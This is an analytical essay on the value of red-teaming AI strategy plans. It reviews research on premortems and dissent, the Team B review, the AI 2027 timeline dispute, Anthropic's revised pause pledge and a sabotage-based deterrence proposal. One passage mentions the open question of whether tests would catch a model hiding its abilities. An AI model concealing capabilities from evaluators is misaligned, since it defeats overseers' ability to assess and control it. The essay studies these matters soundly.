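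Even if criticism had lowered the lawyers' estimates, it wouldn't have helped all of them. The most confident civil lawyers put their chances at about 81% and succeeded 63% of the time. Those who gave estimates of 45% or less averaged 27% and succeeded 48% of the time. Taking 18 points off every estimate would have corrected the first group but lowered the second group's average to 9%, even further from its 48% success rate. Similarly, if a premortem takes 15 points off a laboratory's confidence in each of two safety plans, it doesn't help the laboratory choose between them, because the same plan still looks better.

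Lowering people's confidence may not lead them to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but didn't make people more likely to take steps to improve their results. They also made people blame imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

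The lawyers showed a similar tendency, with only 3.2% of their first reasons concerning the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. If AI companies behave the same way, a laboratory that runs its own premortem will blame the imagined failure on treacherous rivals and slow governments more often than on its own bad tests. That would be a reason to bring in outsiders, although none of these studies compared outsiders with a plan's owners.

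At least one field study found a better result. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a premortem in half the cases and a standard military review of the plan in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less fixated, and they took no longer to plan or finish. The improvement was in performance itself, although an exercise that ends the same day is very different from a safety policy.

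### Better plans, according to judges

Management researchers have spent decades comparing two other ways to organise disagreement. In devil's advocacy, one group makes a plan and another attacks it without having to suggest an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second group builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the groups then debate. For the slowdown plan, a devil's advocate would explain why rivals might not cooperate, while a group using dialectical inquiry would have to write a plan that assumes they won't.

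Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods of organised conflict with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups of business students analysed a case, and judges rated their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again.

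*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Consensus groups didn't, so friendly discussion apparently added little. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied rising middle managers instead of students, and the conflict methods again led to better-rated decisions.

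It is less clear which method works best. In a business game played by students and experienced managers, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry put companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus, and that players liked it more. But in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning task and found that devil's advocates produced better assumptions, although they took longer.

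Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises earlier research as showing that both methods beat relying on an expert's unchallenged plan. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Using an unchallenged plan as the baseline somewhat favours criticism. A laboratory considering another ten hours on a plan needs to know whether criticism beats ten more hours of ordinary work, which is a stronger alternative than leaving an expert's plan unchallenged.

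These ratings are more informative than counts of objections, but they measure judges' opinions rather than outcomes. Judges can recognise a good answer to a business case because there is usually a fairly settled view of what one looks like. Judges of a plan for governing advanced AI would have no such view, and might reward the assumptions they already share.

### Critics who mean it

A devil's advocate may not believe the criticism they offer, and this seems to matter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were all scripted. Participants learned that two others agreed with them that the award should be low. In some versions, a third person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's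 advocate, using the same words in both cases. The researchers then asked participants to list their thoughts about the case.

Sincere dissent led people to think about the case from more angles, whereas the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of further support for what they already believed. A company that tries to prevent groupthink by giving a loyal employee the job of objecting could therefore leave everyone more convinced of their original view.

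*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three kinds of devil's advocate with sincere dissenters who had not been assigned the role, measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. People knew that the first kind of advocate really held the assigned view and that the second disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third thought. The sincere dissenters did better than all three.

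Choosing a real opponent of the plan may not be enough if the laboratory then introduces that person as the official objector, because people can treat whatever an official objector says as part of the job. A sincere critic without that title might be taken more seriously, but the experiments involved strangers, and employees who must keep working with a critic might react differently.

Nemeth and colleagues compared kinds of dissent, so their results don't contradict the studies in which devil's advocacy beat consensus. An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

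### Judgements with known answers

Intelligence agencies have a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, marks in a grid how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes. In 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, though few people had tested them.

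*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the grid method with 50 intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged the probability of several hypotheses from the evidence in a puzzle. The puzzle had correct probabilities, so the researchers could measure each analyst's error. Half of the analysts had recently learned the method and used it, while the other half had no such training and worked however they liked. The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent.

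Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined written notes from what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers probably count as one test. Trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have increased inconsistency and error. A separate experiment by Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction in confirmation bias. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) gives one possible reason for such results, which is that the grid makes analysts consider each item of evidence separately, so they can overlook connections between items. For example, two reports that a rival laboratory has stopped training are worth little more than one if both come from the same press release.

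Simple arithmetic helped the analysts much more than the grid did. Suppose an analyst gives four competing explanations probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Only one can be true, so the figures should add up to 100% rather than 140%, and taking ten points off each fixes that. Mandel and colleagues cut the error by 61% by correcting the figures in roughly this way and then averaging them across analysts.

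Role-play has a much better record than the grid. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green collected real conflicts, such as a pay dispute involving nurses, and disguised them so people wouldn't recognise them. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he asked some people to predict what the parties had decided. He asked others to play the parties and argue the dispute, then used the decision they reached as a forecast. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether people could get the same benefit by just thinking about each party's point of view.

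| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement (Green) | 6 | 28% |
| Game theorists (Green) | 6 | 37% |
| Acting out the roles (Green) | 6 | 64% |
| Guessing at random (Green and Armstrong) | 9 | 28% |
| Thinking about the roles, students (Green and Armstrong) | 9 | 33% |
| Thinking about the roles, experts (Green and Armstrong) | 9 | 31% |
| Acting out the roles (Green and Armstrong) | 9 | 60% |

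People who imagined themselves in somebody else's position did barely better than chance, while groups who acted out the same positions were right about twice as often. This is presumably because each side's moves depend on what the other side has just done, which is hard for one person to work through.

The main weakness is the small number of conflicts. Green's first study had 158 role-play forecasts but covered only six conflicts, and role-play might do worse on six others. The same small group of researchers also ran both studies.

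### The 1976 Team B review

None of these experiments shows what happens when clever, sincere critics attack an important plan and nobody can check for years whether they were right. The US government tried something like this in 1976. Some of its advisers thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces, and George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment from the same secret evidence. Two of their panels covered missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet aims and made Team B famous.

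Pipes's panel looked for the key assumption behind the official estimate, as a strategy red team should. It argued that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The panel believed that the Soviets wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win such a war. By most accounts, its senior members easily outargued the younger CIA analysts who had to defend the estimate.

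Anne Hessing Cahn compared the panel's specific claims with later evidence in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), and some were wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. No discovery could have counted against that argument, because the panel treated both finding the system and failing to find it as signs of a Soviet threat. In 1983 the CIA lowered its estimate of annual growth in Soviet military spending since 1976 from 4–5% to about 2%.

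A later internal review found that the CIA had overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation in its assessments starting in 1974, two years before Team B met. Team B therefore pushed an estimate that was already too high even higher. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet doctrine, and that dispute is harder to settle than one about the number of bombers.

Team B shows that sincere critics can be unreliable. Its members mostly agreed with one another, and a Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. Officials had chosen people who already thought the estimate was too low, and that is what they reported. An AI company could make the same mistake by choosing only critics who think its plan is reckless, or only critics who think it is too cautious.

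This episode gives some support to the low-return view, since a confident critic won the argument but was wrong about much that people could later check. But the bomber forecast also shows that some strategic claims can eventually be scored if critics commit to numbers and dates.

### How similar are plans for advanced AI?

Most of the experiments used tasks people could finish in an afternoon with the information in front of them. The evidence contained the answer, or at least the judges had one in mind. A safety plan may depend on a fact nobody knows yet, such as whether tests would catch a model hiding its abilities. Better discussion won't reveal that fact. At most, it could get people to admit they are relying on a guess and persuade the company to run an experiment.

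Premortems look more promising when someone inside the company already has the relevant knowledge. An engineer may know that a shutdown procedure has never worked in practice, much as the silent team member knew about the laptops, while the executives who approved the plan might not. In that case the company needs someone to speak up, not unusually brilliant critics.

Predicting what rival laboratories would do is fairly similar to predicting Green's conflicts, because in both cases a few parties with different interests have to respond to one another. The role-thinking results suggest giving little weight to a critic who predicts alone what a rival's chief executive would do. The critic can still point out, without making a forecast, that the plan depends on that executive's cooperation.

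Role-play might improve the forecast. Suppose a rival is equally likely to slow down, carry on or speed up, and that a role-play predicts the right choice 60% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two. If the players decide to carry on, the probability that the real rival slows down falls from 33% to 20%, which could matter a lot to a plan that depends on the rival slowing down. But Green's players acted out real disputes in which the parties had already stated their positions. People who play out a future AI crisis, as in some tabletop exercises, must also guess what the technology can do, who controls it and what each side knows, so the 60% figure is probably too high for them.

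The experiments also left out most of the pressures inside a company. Students lose nothing when someone attacks their answer to a business case, whereas an executive may have promised the plan to investors, regulators and staff. Criticism could be more valuable there, because people have stronger reasons to keep quiet about problems, but the same reasons make the company less likely to change the plan. The game developers changed little in their complicated designs even though they had come up with the objections themselves, and an AI company would have to give up far more to change its plan.

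## What happened when AI strategies were criticised?

Most of the experiments ended within a day, so they can't show what happens to an objection to an AI strategy over a year or two. Public disputes are better evidence of that, at least when both sides put their reasoning in writing. Of the three disputes covered here, the most fully documented is about a forecast that many people have planned around. The other two are about a company's promise to pause and a proposal for governments to threaten each other's AI projects.

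### The forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027, and about a year later AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. *AI 2027* is a forecast and recommends no strategy, but other people's plans can depend heavily on its timeline. For example, a funder who accepted that timeline might cancel a ten-year programme to train safety researchers and spend the money immediately.

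An appendix supported the date with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025).

The story depended less on the model than many readers assumed. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says the team did the timelines forecast fairly late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning. When they started writing, 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Faults in the model therefore weaken one argument for 2027, but they can't show that the date is wrong.

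### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. They assigned about a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

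In that case, n doublings take this many months:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hours (about a month and a half of work) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
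| 20,000 hours (about ten years of work) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. This difference shifts the forecast date by 28 months if every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, but by only about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which makes all these dates earlier.

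titotal objected that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder became 2035, but the single most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The forecasters answered in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that the nanosecond test changes one number without adjusting another that depends on it. An AI with a far shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so the curve should move to the right. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't show that doublings get shorter.

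They rely mainly on a conceptual argument for that. METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it. If an AI can eventually do every coding task better than people, however long the task, its time horizon has no upper limit, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also think that going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between long tasks. titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way, partly because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

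METR's 11 data points couldn't settle the dispute. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them, and both fitted closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a time horizon of a few months. The forecasters liked this demonstration, but after thinking more about superexponential growth, they concluded that they should have given it a probability above 45%, which moved them further from titotal on the central assumption.

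### Errors that anyone could check

titotal had much more success with the code. The model needed an estimate of how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and titotal ran its equation backwards to see what it implied about the past. By that equation, AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3–30%.

The cause was a bug in how the code calculated the speed of research. Lifland put that speed at 1.1 times normal in 2025 and 8.5 times normal once a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway between those two points, the code used the geometric mean of the speeds, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. He had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above normal speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

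Fixing this made the median date nine months later. The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they corrected all the problems the two had found and a few smaller ones they had noticed themselves, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

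Lifland and Kokotajlo hadn't expected a change that big. In June, they wrote in their first reply that the criticism wasn't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly could.

Other faults concerned how the team had presented its work. A graph that the team had shared as AI 2027's path didn't come from the model. The second version of the model appeared to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The team corrected the graph, clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from its next model. titotal also apologised for wrongly accusing the team of leaving a number out of its write-up, since the number was in a table.

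These arguments about a strategic forecast had as much ground truth as any jailbreak, because anyone could run the code or look at the table. Critics of a plan written in ordinary prose rarely have that advantage.

The team then rebuilt the model. With Lifland's settings and progressively shorter doubling times in both versions, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding, and the bug explains only part of that change. Revised estimates of the model's inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each added roughly another year.

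### Grading the forecast

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. The team estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
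| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in coding time horizons, compared with a typical run of the model that matched the story | 1 | 1.04 |
| The same growth, compared with the graph the team had published | 1 | 0.66 |

The last two rows describe the same progress in AI, which was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether the prediction is taken from the model or the faulty graph. The error titotal complained about therefore made the forecast harder to score. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging them individually, instead of grouping them by subject first, gives 75%, but that average puts a lot of weight on computing power, which was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions.

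By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate to 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The team also judged that the scenario had been largely wrong about China, which hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

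None of this tests the main forecast, since the superhuman coder in the story arrives in March 2027. Even the end of 2027 may not settle the argument. The chance that no superhuman coder would exist by then was 45% in the original model and 70% in the corrected one, so that outcome would favour the corrected model by a factor of only about 1.6. 2027 was also only the forecasters' most likely single year. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

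The team now relies less on time horizons. Its August update lists "huge weaknesses" in that method. One is that people disagree about how strongly superexponential the growth should be, so they get vastly different dates. titotal had made a similar argument a year earlier, though the team may have reached its view independently.

Its preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI will be able to replace a company's programmers when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the speed-up today were only 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would take 44 months. The new method is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but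 it depends on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

### Should anyone plan around a model like this?

titotal had a broader complaint, which no repair to the code could answer. People were making life decisions based on a shaky model, and titotal thought that plans relying on forecasts of this quality were doomed. The better course would be to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

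The forecasters replied that nobody can avoid taking a position. Law school, for example, has a large cost now and benefits spread over several decades. Going implicitly assumes that advanced AI won't soon make the degree worthless, and staying away because the future is too uncertain assumes that it might. The forecasters agreed that plans should be robust, but said that a robust plan has to work whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They also compared their scenario to military exercises about a war over Taiwan, which can help people prepare without predicting how the war would go.

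Two outside commentators praised the criticism but thought titotal had overreached. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal's standard was sometimes too strict. *The practical value of flawed models* describes titotal as suitably uncertain about AI timelines but far too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

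The forecasters seem right that ignoring the possibility of fast progress is itself a bet. But titotal's objection still matters to a funder deciding how much to stake on one date. If the chance that AI automates coding in 2027 is 30% rather than 55%, a plan that only makes sense in that case looks much worse, while a plan that would also be useful in 2032 looks about the same.

### A company's promise to pause

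Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause work on more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate for them. The key assumption was that Anthropic would keep the promise even if its rivals carried on.

Early critics objected that a voluntary promise of this kind wouldn't survive competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the world may be no safer if a less careful rival takes the lead. The company can also change the policy, since it wrote it. Defenders replied that a public promise is better than none. Breaking it would damage the company's reputation, other laboratories might make the same promise, and lawmakers could later make something similar compulsory.

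In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The headline suggests that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development, which is close to the reason critics had given. The new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

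This comes closer to settling an objection than anything in the AI 2027 dispute, and it took less than two and a half years. The critics were right that the unconditional promise wouldn't last. But the rewrite doesn't show that the old policy had yet required Anthropic to stop, so nobody learned whether it would have. It also doesn't refute the whole defence, because a promise that lasts two years may still influence other companies and proposed laws.

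There is little sign here that the critics did much good by being right. A critic who predicts that a promise will fail may only persuade people to expect less from it. Criticism might have been more useful if it had proposed changes while the promise was still in force. For example, the policy could have specified what rivals would have to do to release Anthropic from its pledge, and required an outside body to confirm that they had done it. Competition might have defeated those terms too, but the company would have had to explain publicly which condition had been met.

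### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments deter each other from racing to dominate the world with AI. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The paper's name for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

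The plan depends on rivals noticing the project in time, recognising it as a bid for dominance, being willing to attack it, and doing enough damage to stop it. Suppose a government thinks its rivals have a 70% chance of noticing in time, a 50% chance of daring to attack and a 60% chance of succeeding if they do. It would then estimate only a 21% chance of being stopped (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6), and might well take the risk.

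Critics of the proposal have mainly argued that, while a nuclear attack is unmistakable, an AI project could approach the danger point gradually, inside buildings that look like any other data centre. They also argue that a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its computers or spread them out, which makes it harder for others to judge what it is doing. A rival that is unsure might attack a harmless project, or strike early because it fears that it will soon be too late.

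The proposal partly answers the complaint that it creates a new danger. According to the proposal, sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and the leading AI powers are already vulnerable to one another. If that's correct, the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, and the sensible response is to make the situation more stable through clearer warnings and better information. But this doesn't establish that the threat is strong enough to deter anyone, which the plan requires.

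Later events could show that the plan had failed, but it would be hard to tell if it had worked. If no state makes a bid for dominance, the threat of sabotage may have prevented it, or no state may have thought it could succeed. Nuclear strategists have the same problem explaining why there has been no nuclear war. For now, critics can help most by identifying the parts of the argument that can be tested. For example, intelligence agencies could check how often their analysts correctly identify what a data centre is used for.

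### What people learn by playing a plan through

Writing out a scenario can expose hidden assumptions, much as a tabletop exercise does. AI 2027 has an ending in which the leading company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and avoids disaster. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make it realistic because a long slowdown needed political conditions they found very hard to believe. He agreed that humanity gets luckier than it should in the published ending.

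This finding is useful to anyone whose plan needs rival laboratories to slow down together. It shows that the hardest part may be getting enough time, and that a plan that works only with a year's pause needs an account of how the world would agree to one. But the result depends on the writers' imagination. Diplomats might have thought of a route to an agreement that three forecasters missed, and someone else could write a more hopeful scenario simply by making its politicians more sensible.

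Tabletop exercises avoid part of this problem because the other players decide how to respond. The AI 2027 team says wargames helped inform its scenario, and defends the scenario by arguing that gaming out a future war leaves people better prepared and less surprised, even if the details are wrong. Both benefits are plausible, but players' choices in an exercise about superintelligence can't be compared with real decisions, as they could be in the role-play experiments.

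Organisers could still measure more than whether participants found the day valuable. They could ask participants before and after the exercise to estimate the probability that rivals would agree to slow down, then check six months later whether anyone had changed a plan. A large shift in those estimates wouldn't prove that participants had become more accurate, since one dramatic game can mislead everyone. A changed plan would at least show that the exercise had affected a decision.

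### What did the criticism cause?

The clearest effect of any of this criticism is the nine-month change to the AI 2027 model. The forecasters traced the change to a specific bug, measured it by running the corrected code, and credited titotal. They might have found the bug anyway, since they admit they would have noticed it if they had tested the model against the past. But they published the model without that test, and it had already reached a huge audience.

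It is much harder to say how far the criticism changed people's beliefs. In July 2025, Lifland moved his own median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything from about 2031 to 2033, citing both the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He had already chosen a later date than his model gave, to allow for mistakes. When a forecaster has made that kind of allowance, correcting an error in the model will change the forecast less than it changes the model's output.

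A revised forecast doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Some readers may have kept a job or redirected a grant because the date moved, but nobody appears to have counted them. Anthropic's critics foresaw the change but didn't prevent it, and pressure from competitors explains the rewrite better than their criticism does. Criticism of the deterrence proposal could matter most if it stopped a government from relying on a threat that wouldn't work, but outsiders would probably never find out.

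Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because they were chosen for being visible. A memo may leave no public trace, whether it persuades a chief executive to drop a bad plan or goes unread. The AI 2027 forecasters were also unusually receptive to criticism, since they had published their code and offered to pay people for finding mistakes in it. A company defending its main safety plan to investors and regulators has much less reason to do either.

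## When is criticism that nobody can score worth paying for?

Critics of AI strategies rarely learn whether they improved a decision, and neither do the people who might pay them. The low-return view becomes a serious argument against funding strategy red-teaming if four claims are true:

- Without scores, nobody can tell good critics from bad ones, so a warning should barely change anyone's mind.
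- People who own a plan seldom act on criticism of it.
- Critics who never find out whether they were right don't improve.
- When nobody can check who is right, the most persuasive writer gets the money and attention.

The reasoning behind these claims comes partly from people who were writing about other subjects, so applying it to strategy red-teaming is an inference.

### Feedback and noisy estimates

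In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models announced a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer them. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which it can test today and which stand in for a goal it can't test yet. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He doesn't seem to hold strategy research to the same standard, since he helped to fund Forethought's. Someone who did could object that a memo about rival laboratories has no proxy task, so its author can't know whether the work is any good.

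*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the team's change but warns of Goodhart's law, since the harder a team works on a proxy task, the further the task may drift from the real goal. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. That argument supports open-ended research better than it supports criticism, and it leaves out everyone whose unmeasured work led nowhere.

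Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more general reason for ignoring claims that nobody can check. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars from three reviews with one that averages 4.75 stars from 200. Most people would sensibly trust the second rating more. He argues that donors should treat estimates of how much good a charity does the same way, adjusting rough ones strongly towards what they would have expected beforehand.

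Suppose a donor expects a typical action to have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of s. If both follow a normal distribution, the donor should now expect:

adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

After the adjustment, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. If the error is always as large as the claim, a claim of X shrinks to X / (1 + X²), so a claim of 100 deserves even less weight than a claim of 10. When a critic with no track record predicts that a safety plan will end in disaster, the prediction looks a lot like a large claim with an equally large error.

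But the plan's promised benefits are usually rough estimates too. Karnofsky writes that when people value one action far above others on thin information, "this is the time when skeptical inquiry is needed most". His argument gives a funder reason both to doubt unproven critics and to have someone criticise the plan.

Choosing between plans makes this worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate tend to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a company compares three equally good plans, and its estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 8.5 points better than it is. The company can correct for this without a critic by discounting all its estimates, but it may need one to find out which plan it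 has overrated.

The right discount for a rough estimate is also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, agreed with adjusting estimates but said the normal and log-normal distributions don't suit every case. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate that certain charities could save a life for $100 and assumed this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of charities covered a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they covered a 10,000-fold range, the figure would be about $4,500. Nobody has measured how widely critics of AI plans vary in cost-effectiveness, so funders lack the data to set the right discount for an unproven critic.

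### What a warning is worth

Even a warning given little weight is valuable if it changes a choice for the better. Suppose a company's safety plan is worth 100 if its key assumption holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the company thinks the assumption has a 70% chance of holding. A safer fallback is worth 60. Without further information, the company should choose the plan, which is worth 70 on average.

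Now a critic examines the assumption and either warns the company or doesn't. Let h be the share of real flaws the critic catches, and f the share of sound plans that draw a false alarm. If the company switches to the fallback after every warning, it gains 60 whenever the critic catches a real flaw, which happens with probability 0.3h. It loses 40 after a false alarm, which happens with probability 0.7f. The average gain is:

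0.3h × 60 − 0.7f × 40 = 18h − 28f

If this is negative, the company should ignore the critic and keep the plan, so the critic adds nothing.

| Critic | Flaws caught | False alarms | Chance the plan is sound after a warning | Best response to a warning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | Use the fallback | 18 |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 37% | Use the fallback | 8.8 |
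| Weak | 55% | 45% | 66% | Keep the plan | 0 |
| Warns about every plan | 100% | 100% | 70% | Keep the plan | 0 |
| Good or weak, equally likely | 67.5% | 32.5% | 53% | Use the fallback | 3.05 |

A warning from the weak critic lowers the chance that the plan is sound from 70% to 66%. But at 66% the plan is still worth more than the fallback, so the company would do the same thing with or without the critic.

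The last row shows that hiring a critic can be worthwhile even when nobody can tell good critics from weak ones. The company doesn't know which kind it has hired, yet hiring still adds about 3. If it could tell, it would listen to the good critic and ignore the weak one, for an average gain of 4.4. Being able to score critics is therefore worth about 1.35 here.

A sceptic can reply that far fewer than half of critics are good. If a share q of critics are good, acting on every warning adds 11.5q − 2.7, which is positive only if q is above about 23%. Below that share, the company should pay for unscored criticism only if it can find a way to score it. Scores would add the most, about 2, when q is near 23%.

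The fallback matters just as much. If it were worth only 40, the good critic would add 1.2. A critic of unknown quality would add nothing, because the plan would still be the better choice after that critic's warning. A company with no decent alternative gains little from hearing that its plan may fail. It would do better to pay someone to develop an alternative, or to hire a critic who can also propose one.

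All the numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often critics of AI plans catch real flaws or raise false alarms. The example also gives the company a clear choice between two options. A laboratory that has already promised its plan to investors would lose something by switching, so it would need a more reliable warning to justify the change.

### When criticism changes decisions

If the company acts on only one warning in ten, whoever gives it, the gain from a critic of unknown quality falls from 3.05 to 0.3. Criticism can still be worth paying for if the stakes are large and the critic is cheap. If the plan is worth $100 million when it works, a gain of 0.3 is about $300,000, or 12 times the cost of a $25,000 critique.

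GiveWell has published an unusually detailed record of how criticism affected its choices. In 2023, it red-teamed the case for its four top charities. According to GiveWell, a team of its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell expected the findings to lead to $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to prevent a similar amount.

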